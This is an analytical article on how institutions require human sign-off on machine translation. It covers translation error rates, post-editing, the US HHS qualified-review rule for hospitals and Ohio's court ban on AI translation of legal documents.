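# When institutions require human sign-off on AI output: lessons from machine translation

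## Machine translation, post-editing and certification

Machine translation is translation produced by software, either a dedicated system such as Google Translate or DeepL or a general language model such as ChatGPT. Courts, hospitals and government agencies use it to reach people who do not read the official language well. US law describes these people as having limited English proficiency and requires many public bodies to give them language help. Because a mistake in a court notice or a prescription can do damage, many institutions require human sign-off, meaning that a named or qualified person must review or approve the output before anyone uses it. Some ban the software for certain documents.

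A rule requiring human sign-off usually has a trigger, a condition that makes review compulsory, such as a document's effect on the reader's rights. It may also define a qualified translator, typically as someone who passes tests of accuracy, ethics and competence in both languages. Lawmakers now face similar choices about other AI output, from clinical messages to court filings. Translation is a good place to look for evidence because a reviewer can compare a translation with its source text and count the errors, whereas an AI-drafted decision on a benefits claim has no equivalent source text.

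### How a fluent sentence comes out wrong

Early machine translation systems ran on hand-written rules. Statistical systems followed in the 1990s and neural networks in the 2010s (Minder, Mestivier and Kübler, 2026, *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*). Most of the strongest systems today are language models. These models split the source text into short pieces and write the translation one piece at a time. At each step, they compute the probability of every possible next piece, given the source and the translation so far. Some developers add further steps. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts and redrafts each passage. Language models then compare the drafts in pairs and select one by voting.

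The basic procedure does not guarantee that the translation preserves every fact in the source. The model has learned from enormous amounts of well-formed text, so its output nearly always reads well, even when the meaning is wrong.

Three invented English-to-Spanish examples show the problem. "Take one tablet a day for no more than five days" becomes *Tome una pastilla al día*, which omits the five-day limit. "Do not eat before the test" becomes *Coma antes de la prueba*, which drops the negation and tells the patient to eat. "Your hearing is on June 13" becomes *Su audiencia es el 30 de junio*, which changes the 13 to 30. All three Spanish sentences are grammatical, and a Spanish speaker would have no particular reason to doubt them.

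These are critical errors, meaning they could change what a reader does or what happens to them. In *Machine Translation*, a guide for US state courts, Spulak (2025) warns that a person given the wrong hearing date could miss the hearing and face arrest, or lose the case by default. Specialists in translation quality use "critical" more narrowly. Minder and colleagues score a minor error as 1 point, a major one as 5 and a critical one as 25, and count an error as critical only if it makes the content so false or unusable that someone has to rewrite it. A wrong hearing date is quick to fix, so a definition based on consequences suits courts and hospitals better than one based on how much rewriting an error requires.

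Errors of meaning remain common in ordinary use. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) examined 5,000 real-world samples from the team's previous translation model and found at least one accuracy problem in 56.0% of them and an omission or addition in 21.2%. The successor model cut the share with omissions or additions by 74%, which would leave it between 5 and 6%. AI judges marked the samples, and "accuracy problem" includes many harmless slips, so these figures are not rates of critical error.

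The person who receives the translation is unlikely to notice any of this. Spulak quotes the American Translators Association's warning that someone who cannot read both languages will never know whether the software guessed correctly. Back-translation is a partial remedy, in which software translates the output back into the source language so that a clerk or nurse who reads only that language can compare it with the original. This would probably expose the wrong date above, but it can also hide a fault, because the second pass may turn a clumsy or ambiguous phrase back into the writer's sensible original.

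### How good the best systems are

The fullest public comparison comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers run dozens of systems on fresh texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human judgments in 16 language pairs. In 14 of them, bilingual annotators marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. The organisers deliberately chose difficult passages where they had enough material.

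| Language pair | Best machine score | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| English to Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| English to Serbian | 94.2 | 88.7 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 92.9 | 90.1 |
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| English to Ukrainian | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| English to Czech | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| English to Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
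| English to Italian | 79.4 | none collected |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| English to Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 |

Different people scored different languages, so scores are comparable only within each row. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in the top group in 14 of the 16 language pairs and matched or beat human translation in ten. However, Kocmi and colleagues note that the human translations came from agencies and were not necessarily revised as thoroughly as a sworn or published translation. The results therefore don't show that the model would beat a careful court translator.

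The choice of system matters as much as the language. In Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1 led with 77.0, while Gemini scored 60.6. Many systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead. In Icelandic, the best system scored ten points below the human translation, and the second-best scored nineteen below it. None of the Maasai translations was usable, and the annotators barely agreed with one another about them.

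The 2025 round did not include Spanish, the language most often needed by people with limited English proficiency in the United States. A year earlier, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024) reported that the best English-to-Spanish output was close to flawless.

Newer models are stronger still, but quality varies widely between products. On texts from the 2026 round in 20 language pairs, *Hy-MT3* reports average scores from AI judges of 89.5 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 89.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, against 66.5 for Microsoft Translator. The top score, 92.6, went to a DeepSeek model that was also one of the two judges, so it may be inflated. A hospital that uses machine translation could be using a high-scoring product or a low-scoring one.

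None of these numbers measures the rate of critical errors. A score of 90 does not mean that one sentence in ten is wrong, and one wrong digit in a date could lower a passage's score by only a few points but cause someone to go to court on the wrong day.

### What "human in the loop" can mean

Officials and vendors often promise a "human in the loop". The phrase covers at least four arrangements that protect the reader to very different degrees.

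In post-editing, a person corrects a machine translation against the source text. Full post-editing aims to match the quality of a human translation in meaning, style and terminology. ISO 18587, the international standard published in 2017, sets requirements for full post-editing and for the people who do it. Post-editors must have a degree in translation or a related field, another degree plus two years of professional experience, or five years of professional experience without a degree. Minder and colleagues had two groups post-edit machine-translated scientific abstracts, one made up of translators and linguists and the other of experts in the abstracts' subject. The two groups' corrected texts differed significantly in terminology and fluency.

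There is some evidence that careful post-editing produces very good text. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) used an automatic measure to rank the 2026 entries in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*. Post-edited human translation came first or second in every language pair where it was included, with an average rank of 1.3, while human translation from scratch averaged 13.3. However, an automatic measure may reward polish as well as accuracy, and they leave that question to human judges.

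Light post-editing aims only to make the text correct and understandable. The post-editor still compares it with the source and corrects wrong meanings, but leaves clumsy phrasing alone. In principle, light post-editing should catch a wrong hearing date just as full post-editing would, but post-editors usually get less time per page for it. A rule that requires only that a translation be "post-edited" does not specify which kind an agency has to pay for.

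In a spot check, a reviewer reads a sample and nobody reads the rest. This can reveal that a system is bad, but it corrects almost none of the errors. Suppose that 2% of the sentences in a batch of 10,000 contain a critical error and that a reviewer checks 50 at random. Even a reviewer who never misses an error has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of finding no critical errors, and would then pass a batch with 200 sentences that contain one.

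A certified translation carries a signed statement that it is complete and accurate and that the signer is competent. The signature makes a person responsible for the translation, but it alone does not show whether that person translated from scratch, post-edited every line or only skimmed a machine's draft. Whether a certificate improves accuracy depends on what the signer did before signing and on what happens to signers who certify inaccurate translations.

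Labels can at least show readers whether someone has reviewed a translation. ASTM F2575-23, a US standard for translation, recommends two labels. MasterWord's *Checklist*, a language company's guide to a US health rule, lists them as "bilingually reviewed translation" and "unedited machine translation". An editor who reads only the target language can smooth the machine's prose, and may make its errors harder to spot, but cannot review the translation bilingually. Read literally, the second label would also cover most of a spot-checked batch.

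All four arrangements assume written text. Interpretation deals with speech, usually live, which is harder for software to handle. The software must first recognise the words, and Spulak lists regional dialects, soft or accented voices and the absence of spoken punctuation among the difficulties. Speech was also the most difficult material in the 2025 WMT round, where the best system for English to Italian scored 86.1 on news and 71.9 on speech. Live speech also leaves no draft for anyone to correct before the listener hears the translation. An institution can put a human interpreter in the room or restrict what the software may be used for, but having someone approve each sentence first would make the conversation extremely slow.

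### Counting the errors that reach readers

Reviewers may miss more errors when they work from a machine's draft. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, or to overlook problems the machine didn't detect. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying pilots and automated cockpits. A post-editor may read *30 de junio*, glance at "June 13" and move on because the sentence looks finished, whereas the same person translating from scratch would have to read the date to write it.

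A short formula gives the number of critical errors that reach readers after review:

R = N × e × (1 − d) + N × a

Here N is the number of sentences and e is the share of them with a critical error. The detection rate, d, is the share of those errors that the reviewer notices and corrects. In the last term, a is the share of sentences into which the reviewer introduces a new critical error.

In another invented example, the machine translates 10,000 sentences, with e = 2%, d = 70% and a = 0.1%. It makes 200 critical errors. The reviewer catches 140, leaves 60 and adds 10, so 70 reach readers, compared with 200 without review.

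The second term becomes important as machines improve, though it looks negligible in that example. Review reduces the total only while e × d is larger than a. With the same reviewer, the break-even value of e is about 0.14%, or 14 bad sentences in 10,000. If the machine makes only 10 critical errors in 10,000 sentences, the reviewer leaves 3 and adds 10, so readers get 13 errors instead of 10. This calculation probably overstates the benefit of review, because it holds d at 70%. People who find an error once in a thousand sentences probably look less hard than people who find one on every page, and experiments show that even professional post-editors miss some of the errors they are looking for.

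Needless changes introduce new errors, at least when software does the editing. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 as a post-editor of machine translations, with automatic quality scores in view. The model rewrote more than 99% of the documents, and a measure of how well content such as numbers survived fell from 0.863 to 0.839. Marking suspected errors lowered the measure slightly further, to 0.834, because flagging a number prompted the model to change it even where it had been right. Telling the model to change as little as possible raised the measure to 0.911. Human reviewers may behave differently, but a rule-maker could sensibly give them the same instruction.

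The other way to save effort is to have reviewers read only the doubtful sentences. Quality estimation software predicts how good a translation is, or marks likely errors, without a reference translation. Suppose it flags 2,000 of the 10,000 sentences, and those contain 160 of the 200 critical errors. A reviewer who reads only the flagged sentences catches 112 errors and adds 2, so 90 reach readers. Full review would let through 20 fewer, but the reviewer would have to read five times as many sentences.

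Reviewing only the sentences that the software flags is worthwhile if it flags the right ones. When Kanojia and colleagues used quality-estimation models to choose the best of several translations for each of 3,277 documents, about 145 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Several had the best score of any candidate for their document. A reviewer who opened only the low-scoring translations might never have seen them.

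## US hospitals and the rule on qualified review

Under a 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whether a US hospital must have a machine translation reviewed depends on what the text is about (45 CFR 92.201(c)(3)). The rule is based on Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health services that receive federal money. The ban on national origin discrimination can cover language because people who speak little English, or their families, have often come from another country. A hospital that makes no effort to communicate with them may therefore be breaking civil rights law.

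Almost the whole health system has to comply with the rule. *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025), a guide for the National Health Law Program, lists hospitals, clinics, doctors' offices, nursing homes, insurers and state Medicaid agencies. According to the guide, more than 25.6 million people in the US have limited English proficiency.

The rule itself is one sentence long. In eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the government's online copy of the regulation, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these situations:

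- The text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of a person with limited English proficiency (the rights trigger).
- Accuracy is essential (the accuracy trigger).
- The source text is complex, non-literal or technical (the difficulty trigger).

Any one of the rule's triggers is enough to require review by a qualified translator. Under the definition HHS adopted, qualified translators must have shown that they can write and understand both languages. They must also translate accurately and impartially, use any specialist vocabulary the text needs, and follow the profession's ethics, including confidentiality.

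### A discharge sheet, a consent form and a cafeteria notice

A discharge sheet tells patients which medicines to take at home, how to look after a wound and when to call a doctor, so it easily meets the accuracy trigger. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, give the example of a sheet that told parents to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which runs through the nose to the stomach, before each feeding. The translation called it a "test tube". A word like "nasogastric" would also meet the difficulty trigger.

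A consent form meets the rule's rights trigger for qualified review, because patients who cannot read about the risks of an operation have not really agreed to them. The form is usually technical too. HHS evidently regards consent forms and discharge papers as important, since Youdelman and de Kervor list both among the documents that must carry a notice of free language help in English and at least 15 other languages.

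Whether a hospital must have a machine translation reviewed depends on the sentence, not the kind of document. A hospital can post a machine translation of "The cafeteria closes at 7 p.m." without review because the sentence meets none of the triggers. "Today's soup contains peanuts" requires review because accuracy is essential. "Grab a bite on us" is non-literal, so a strict reading of the rule would also send it to a qualified translator, even though a bad translation would probably do no more than confuse a visitor.

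The rule joins its triggers with "or", so a harmless text can need review merely because it contains an idiom. This is a weakness in the design. The rights and accuracy triggers concern how much damage an error would do, while the difficulty trigger concerns how likely an error is, and a hospital deciding how to use its translators' time would want to weigh the two together.

The rule also leaves some doubt about which machine translations hospitals can use without review. The preceding paragraph, 92.201(c)(2), requires a qualified translator whenever the regulation requires a translation, and HHS wrote that this duty applies whether a person or a machine does the translating. On a strict reading, hospitals could lawfully use unreviewed output only for texts they had no duty to translate. HHS must have thought some texts could go unreviewed, since it gave advice on how to handle them. The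 cafeteria's hours are probably a fair example.

### From a preamble to a binding rule

HHS first took a position in its original Section 1557 regulation, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2016). Some commenters had asked for a ban on automated translation, arguing that the software handled medical and insurance vocabulary badly, especially in less common languages. HHS refused because a ban might hold back a technology that was developing quickly. It also pointed to tools that helped translators, such as translation memory, which stores previously translated phrases.

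The department accepted, though, that raw output could be dangerous in medical documents. A hospital that relied on automated translation alone would meet its obligations only if a qualified translator checked the output and made any necessary corrections. This amounted to full or light post-editing, though the department didn't use the term. The trade publication Slator said at the time that it was probably among the first legislation to involve post-editing.

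The sentence appeared in the preamble, the long explanation that US agencies publish alongside a regulation, so strictly it wasn't legislation. The regulation itself required a qualified translator but did not mention machines.

A replacement regulation in 2020 did not mention them either, and it loosened the general duty. The 2016 text required hospitals to take reasonable steps to give "each" person with limited English proficiency meaningful access, while the 2020 text referred only to access for such people in general. Plaintiffs challenged the change in federal court, arguing that it removed the need to consider each patient's case.

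In 2022, HHS proposed to restore the duty to each patient and add a provision on machine translation to the regulation. In *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2022), the department acknowledged that the software had become more accurate but thought errors could still have serious consequences. It cited complaints from the pandemic, when some people could not sign up for COVID-19 vaccines on machine-translated websites or found the translations confusing. It also cited a literature review that had found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings" in every language and every type of system.

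The vaccine complaints are still good evidence that public bodies will publish unreviewed output if nothing stops them. The literature review is out of date because all of its studies are from before August 2022, and so predate ChatGPT and the language models that now lead translation tests.

Some commenters on the proposal wanted a qualified translator to check every machine translation and hospitals to tell patients whenever they had used one. A commenter pointed to a state health department's website whose Spanish version translated "the vaccine is not required" as "the vaccine is not necessary". Insurers and other providers replied that machine translation could save money in some cases. Others wanted an exception for emergencies or thought the rule made too little allowance for better software.

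In the final rule of May 2024, HHS kept the three triggers as proposed. On cost, it replied that the software still had significant potential for error and that the rule struck a suitable balance between convenience and the critical nature of communication in health care. The reply included no estimate of what review would cost or how many errors it would prevent. HHS promised to monitor future technology and revisit the rule as needed.

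HHS did not add an exception for emergencies to the rule's text, but it explained how it would interpret the rule in those cases. If an ambulance crew must treat someone urgently and has no other language help, it may be reasonable to use machine translation while someone finds a qualified interpreter. A qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable. By then the patient has already acted on it, so the check can only help correct a misunderstanding afterward.

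HHS also declined to set deadlines, saying in both 2016 and 2024 that no single definition of "timely" could fit every situation. Commenters in the earlier round had asked for written translations within 30 days of the final English version, which would have been far too slow for a discharge sheet. Help must come at a time and place that avoids effectively denying the patient a service or right. One commenter in 2024 said that a small rural provider would struggle to find an interpreter at midnight on a Saturday. HHS replied that it could take location and timing into account in deciding whether a provider had taken "reasonable steps". That flexibility applies to the general duty, but the sentence on machine translation contains no such qualification.

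The final rule is firmer than the 2016 preamble because it puts the review requirement in the regulation itself. It also applies to fewer cases. The preamble called for review whenever a hospital relied on software alone to translate a written document, while the final rule requires it only when one of the triggers applies.

### The December 2024 letter

On December 5, 2024, the director of HHS's Office for Civil Rights sent health organisations a letter explaining their duties, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024). The letter repeated the triggers and the ambulance example, and gave July 5, 2025 as the date for full compliance with the language provisions. It also included the final rule's recommendation that hospitals warn patients of possible errors when a translation doesn't need review.

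One passage of the letter could mislead a hospital. In describing when review is unnecessary, HHS listed the absence of each trigger and joined the items with "or". Taken literally, that would excuse a hospital from reviewing a plainly worded dosage instruction, because the language isn't complex. Under the regulation, any one trigger requires review, so a hospital can skip it only when all three are absent. The regulation prevails over the letter, which includes a statement that it does not bind the public.

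The law firm McDermott Will & Emery, in *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, took the letter as a sign that HHS was serious about enforcement, because the department rarely issues such letters. The firm was less sure whether the next administration would share that priority.

### What counts as a review

The rule requires a review but does not specify how thorough it must be or whether the reviewer must compare the translation with the source. In the 2016 preamble, HHS expected the translator to edit, but the word "edit" is missing from the 2024 text, and in the letter HHS referred to a translator who would "proofread" the output. Another paragraph of the rule requires language help to be accurate, so a hospital can't lawfully hand out a translation in which its reviewer has found a wrong dose.

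Spot-checking would probably not comply, because the regulation refers to review of "the translation", and a patient whose sheet fell outside the sample would receive a translation that nobody had reviewed. A vendor's promise of "human-reviewed" output isn't enough either. One commenter warned that companies might add a token amount of human review to their products, and HHS answered that a qualified translator would still have to review the output of any such product where the rule requires it.

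The rule does not explicitly require the review to come before the patient receives the translation. HHS clearly reads it that way, since it considers a later check justified only in urgent circumstances.

The rule also sets no maximum error rate or minimum detection rate, and it does not require hospitals to test whether their reviewers find planted errors. It does not require certification either. When HHS made the same decision about interpreters, it reasoned that certification standards were inconsistent and that many languages had no certification. Hospitals may choose how to assess their translators, although HHS warned in its letter that staff members' own claims of proficiency are not sufficient. The definition does not cover skill at post-editing.

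HHS was more exact about video interpreting in the same regulation. The eCFR lists requirements for the connection, the sharpness of the picture, the size of the interpreter's face on the screen and staff training. A hospital could therefore check its video link for compliance much more easily than its translation review.

Record-keeping is another gap. If a patient wants a relative to interpret, the hospital must document the request and the relative's agreement. But the provision on machine translation does not require hospitals to record which software they used, who reviewed the output, how long the review took or what the reviewer changed. Without such records, an investigator who finds an error on a patient's sheet may be unable to tell whether a reviewer missed it or never saw the sheet. The hospital also loses the easiest source of data on how often its reviewers catch errors.

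### Enforcement in 2026

As of July 20, 2026, the regulations still contained the rule with all three triggers. Courts have blocked some provisions of the 2024 regulation, but HHS treated the language provisions as binding in its letter. A year later, after an executive order had named English the official language, Youdelman and de Kervor still described review by a qualified translator as mandatory.

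It is much less clear how actively HHS enforces the rule in late 2026, and hospitals have little public evidence to judge by. Enforcement usually starts with a complaint to the Office for Civil Rights, which assesses each case on its facts. Patients can sue in some circumstances. Youdelman and de Kervor note that under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the older law on which much of this system is based, patients can sue only for intentional discrimination, while the government can also act against unintentional discrimination. A hospital that skips review to save time may have no intent to discriminate. Patients can also sue for malpractice, and a study commissioned by the National Health Law Program identified 35 malpractice and negligence cases connected with failures in language help.

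Complaints are a poor way to find bad translations because patients seldom notice errors in fluent text. People complained about vaccine websites because the pages were confusing or the forms didn't work. Patients wouldn't complain about a readable sheet with the wrong dose until somebody got hurt, and they might not complain even then.

### Errors in discharge instructions

Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how often the software makes mistakes that matter. Two early studies tested Google Translate on emergency department instructions. *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong et al., 2019) found 92% of sentences accurate in Spanish and 81% in Chinese. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira et al., 2021) covered more languages and found accuracy ranging from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian.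 The software has changed since then, but later studies have also found large gaps between languages.

The study by Martos and colleagues is the most informative recent one because it tested real paperwork and included human translations for comparison. They took 34 discharge instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had issued between May 2023 and May 2024, with a median length of 243 words, and divided them into 148 sections. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated all of them into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. Other professional translators then scored the sections without knowing whether a person or the software had translated them. The same person scored both versions of each section, but not consecutively.

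The scorers rated each error's severity from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant that the error could harm the patient, 2 that it could impair care, and 3 that it could delay care. Martos and colleagues called errors with any of these three scores clinically impactful, and they correspond roughly to critical errors. The table gives the share of sections, and of whole instruction sheets, with at least one clinically impactful error.

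| Language | Sections, software | Sections, professional | Whole sheets, software | Whole sheets, professional | Detection rate needed to match the professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% | 0% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% | 67% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% | 62% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% | 86% |

The last column is calculated from the section counts. In Vietnamese, for example, the software produced 60 faulty sections and the professionals 20, so a reviewer would have to correct two-thirds of the software's faulty sections to do as well as a professional translating from scratch. This assumes that the reviewer adds no new errors. In Somali, a reviewer would have to rewrite nearly every section, and starting again would probably be quicker.

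In Spanish, the software and the professionals each made clinically significant errors in ten sections. The software was clearly worse only in fluency, which matters less for safety than the other qualities the scorers rated. But patients receive whole sheets, and the results for those were less encouraging. Eight of the 34 machine-translated Spanish sheets contained a clinically significant error, compared with four of the professionally translated ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 34 sheets the study could easily have missed a real difference.

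Professional translators made errors too. More than half of their Chinese sheets contained at least one that was clinically significant. Some of this probably reflects strict scoring, since an error that might delay care was enough for a score of 3. Even so, the qualified reviewers the rule relies on come from the same profession as these translators.

The differences between languages are far larger than any others in the table, but none of the rule's triggers depends on language, so a Spanish discharge sheet and a Somali one need the same review. HHS could defend this by arguing that a hospital may not know how well its software handles each language, and that the ranking changes with every new product. But the language is at least as useful as the presence of an idiom in the source for deciding where an hour of a translator's time would prevent the most harm.

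The choice of software may partly explain the poor result outside Spanish. Before the study, the hospital compared a dedicated translation system with a language model on two instructions per language. The language services team preferred the dedicated system, as did the hospital's informatics leaders, who feared that a language model would invent content. This caution may have led them to the weaker product, since Microsoft Translator trailed the leading language models by a wide margin in the Hy-MT3 comparison. Adding the hospital's own translated documents to the system helped only in Vietnamese, and the vendor did not offer that option for Somali.

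Studies of language models have been more encouraging. *Beyond translation* (2026), a review of AI interpreting in health care, summarises an experiment in which Kong and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate to translate English discharge instructions. In Spanish and Chinese, more than 90% of sentences had no error that could affect the patient's understanding or the clinical instructions. In Russian, the share was about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and about 80% for Google Translate, and up to 6% of the instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error.

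Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, tested Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, on 100 sets of instructions. Spanish-speaking physicians and medical interpreters judged the translations accurate. This finding supports the Seattle result for Spanish, with a different kind of system and different judges, but it doesn't show whether Somali translations are accurate.

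These percentages don't reliably show progress, because the studies used different methods. Kong and colleagues counted sentences, while Martos and colleagues counted sections of roughly 30 to 80 words, which are more likely to contain an error. The judges and the definitions of harm also differed. The research lags well behind the products. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), which covers Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese, tested the September 2024 public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. Today's best models would probably do considerably better in Chinese and Vietnamese than the system in Seattle did. A hospital that wanted to rely on that improvement would need to test its own software on its own sheets, in each language.

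### What review costs

Published hospital studies have concentrated on accuracy and offer little guidance on what post-editing would cost. The closest model is a public health study, *Machine Translation of Public Health Materials From English to Chinese* (2015), in which six translators with experience in health-related work corrected 25 documents that Google Translate had put into Chinese. The documents were web pages, letters, fact sheets and brochures of 340 to 914 words. At least two translators corrected each one, so the researchers could compare their work and calculate average times and average scores for accuracy and fluency. A hospital could run the same experiment on discharge sheets and add a group of translators working from scratch to measure how much time the software saved.

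If a post-editor corrects 800 words an hour and costs the hospital $50 an hour, the median sheet in Seattle, at 243 words, would take 18 minutes and cost about $15. The longest, at 1,177 words, would take nearly an hour and a half. Both the speed and the hourly cost are guesses, and a bad Somali draft would take far longer to correct than a good Spanish one.

Martos and colleagues report that translation services might return a document to a hospital within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances, but more commonly need several days. If a sheet takes two days to come back and someone spends 18 minutes working on it, that work is less than 1% of the wait. Most of the delay would come from the queue and from having no one on duty who reads the language. Better software shortens the editing but not the queue, as long as every sheet has to join it.

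### Patients who go home with English instructions

The main argument against compulsory review is that it delays the translation, and patients don't stay in hospital until it is ready. If review takes two days, the patient goes home with a sheet in English, and those two days may be when the instructions matter most. On this view, an unreviewed translation should be compared with the English sheet the patient can't read, rather than with a perfect translation that doesn't exist yet. A rule meant to protect people with limited English proficiency would then leave them worse off.

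HHS's evidence gives the argument some support. In its 2022 proposal, HHS cited research on the difficulties that patients with limited English proficiency had during the pandemic, including not receiving important medical paperwork in their own language. It also associated language barriers with poor use of medication and fewer follow-up visits. *Beyond translation* cites a study in which any language assistance improved patients' comprehension and adherence compared with improvised efforts.

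A hospital that gives a patient only the English sheet because the translation is still in the queue has probably broken the rule. Under the general duty, it must still take reasonable steps to give each patient meaningful access, and the help must be timely. A nurse can call a telephone interpreter and go through the sheet before the patient leaves. In 2016 HHS described a similar arrangement for long documents, in which staff summarise the text aloud and a qualified interpreter conveys the summary, if that is enough for the patient to understand.

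That reply is legally correct but incomplete in practice, because patients forget much of what they hear at discharge. Hospitals give them written instructions for this reason. Someone who needs to know at two in the morning whether a child's fever is high enough to call the doctor can't ask the interpreter who was at the hospital the day before.

A better objection to releasing machine translations immediately is that a wrong instruction can be worse than an unreadable one. A patient with an English sheet knows that they can't read it and may ask a neighbour or phone the hospital, but a patient with a fluent translation that gives the wrong dose has no reason to ask anyone. The case for immediate release therefore depends on how many sheets are wrong.

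At the error rates in the Seattle study, about 24 of 100 Spanish-speaking patients given the machine translation immediately would have a sheet with a clinically significant error. If they waited for a professional translation, about 12 would, but all 100 would have nothing they could read in the meantime. Many of those errors would only delay care, and most of the instructions on a faulty sheet would still be right. For Spanish, immediate release therefore seems better whenever the wait is long. For Somali, 97 of 100 patients would receive a faulty sheet, which is too many to justify immediate release. Chinese and Vietnamese fall in between, and the better choice for them probably depends on whether a hospital's current software is much better than the system in the study.

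Hospitals can avoid much of the dilemma by translating standard texts in advance. Of the 34 instructions in Seattle, 27 consisted entirely of templates that staff reuse for many patients. A qualified translator can translate a template once, with no patient waiting, and the hospital can hand it out for years. The sample wasn't random, because Martos and colleagues picked a range of diagnoses and avoided repeating templates, so the share across the hospital may be different. But the sample suggests that the hard cases are the minority of instructions in which a doctor has typed something specific to the patient.

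For those, a hospital could give the patient a machine translation immediately, labelled as unreviewed, have an interpreter go through the doses and warning signs by telephone, and send the reviewed version the next day. The legality of this is doubtful. A discharge sheet meets the accuracy trigger, and HHS has accepted a later check only in urgent circumstances, with an ambulance crew as its example. An ordinary discharge on a Saturday night may not qualify. HHS could settle the question by allowing later review for languages in which a hospital has tested its software, if an interpreter explains the sheet and the reviewer has a deadline. The hospital would also need a reliable way to get corrections to patients at home.

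## Ohio's ban and Orange County's reviewed court translations

Courts, like hospitals, are short of interpreters. The public radio station WYSO (2025) reported that demand for court interpreters in Ohio has tripled since 2014 while the roster has shrunk. Another station, WVXU (2025), reported that the state had about 250 certified interpreters. Only four worked in Haitian Creole, and all lived out of state. The shortage also affects written documents, because interpreters often translate them aloud (sight translation).

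The Supreme Court of Ohio responded by making it easier to qualify as an interpreter, but barred AI from translating anything that could affect a case. The Superior Court of Orange County, California, built its own translation tool and, when interpreters ran short, used it far more widely than it had planned.

### Ohio's Rule 87

Rule 87 is one of Ohio's Rules of Superintendence, which govern how the state's courts are run. The Supreme Court of Ohio published a draft for comment in April 2025 (*Amendments to the Rules of Superintendence for the Courts of Ohio*, 2025). Some of the comments were broadly supportive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ohio Justices Mull Using AI to Translate Some Court Information* (2025). An advisory committee reviewed all the comments on August 21 and made changes (Johnson and Romero, *2025 Annual Report on the Advisory Committee on Language Services*, 2025). All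 seven justices concurred in adopting the rule on October 30 (Supreme Court of Ohio, *Administrative Actions*, 2025), and it took effect on November 13.

The draft barred courts from using AI to translate "substantive legal writings", which included legal forms, court orders, probation conditions and anything similar that might affect the outcome of a case or a person's constitutional or civil rights. Courts could use AI to translate "non-substantive, non-legal writings", such as websites, chatbots, signs and opening hours, if they clearly disclosed this and warned of possible errors. The draft also barred AI interpretation in legal proceedings, including translated captions. The rule covers what courts translate, not translations that parties file as evidence.

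The adopted rule keeps the draft's ban, permission and duty to disclose, according to the court's own summary, Court News Ohio's *Supreme Court Adopts Changes to Court Interpreter Rules* (2025). The wording on review may have become slightly firmer. The draft read, "When possible, the court may review the translated pages", which gave courts a permission they already had. Heisig (2025), in *Ohio Justices Allow Courts to Use AI for Some Interpretations*, reports that under the adopted rule courts "should" have a qualified translator or native speaker review such pages when possible. This is only advice, so a court can still publish a page without review.

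Rule 87 became Supreme Court of Ohio Rule 9.09 on July 1, 2026, when the court's *Rules of Superintendence Restructuring* (2026) reorganised the whole set of rules.

### Review that is optional or useless

Neither half of Ohio's rule requires a person to review a machine translation. A court can put an unchecked machine translation on a sign. But on a strict reading, a court would break the rule if it had software draft the translation of a court order, even if a certified translator then corrected every line, because the draft rule barred any use of AI "in translating" such writings. The HHS rule for hospitals, by contrast, allows a machine-translated discharge sheet once a qualified translator has reviewed it.

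Ohio's approach has some logic. Checking a sign may not be worth a translator's time if a mistake would do little harm, and a court may not want to rely on a reviewer to catch errors in a plea or an order if even one would be intolerable. One official gave WYSO the example of a defendant who thinks he is pleading guilty to stealing a toolbox when the device has told him it was a dump truck.

However, a ban doesn't eliminate critical errors, because human translators make them too, as the professionals in the Seattle hospital study did. The case for applying Ohio's ban to written translation therefore depends on whether a translator who corrects a machine's draft leaves more critical errors than one who starts from scratch. The commentary attached to the draft ban was about speech and did not address this question. It listed the risks of errors, misrepresentation and breaches of privacy, and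 cited the state law requirement that courts appoint a "qualified" interpreter and put that person under oath.

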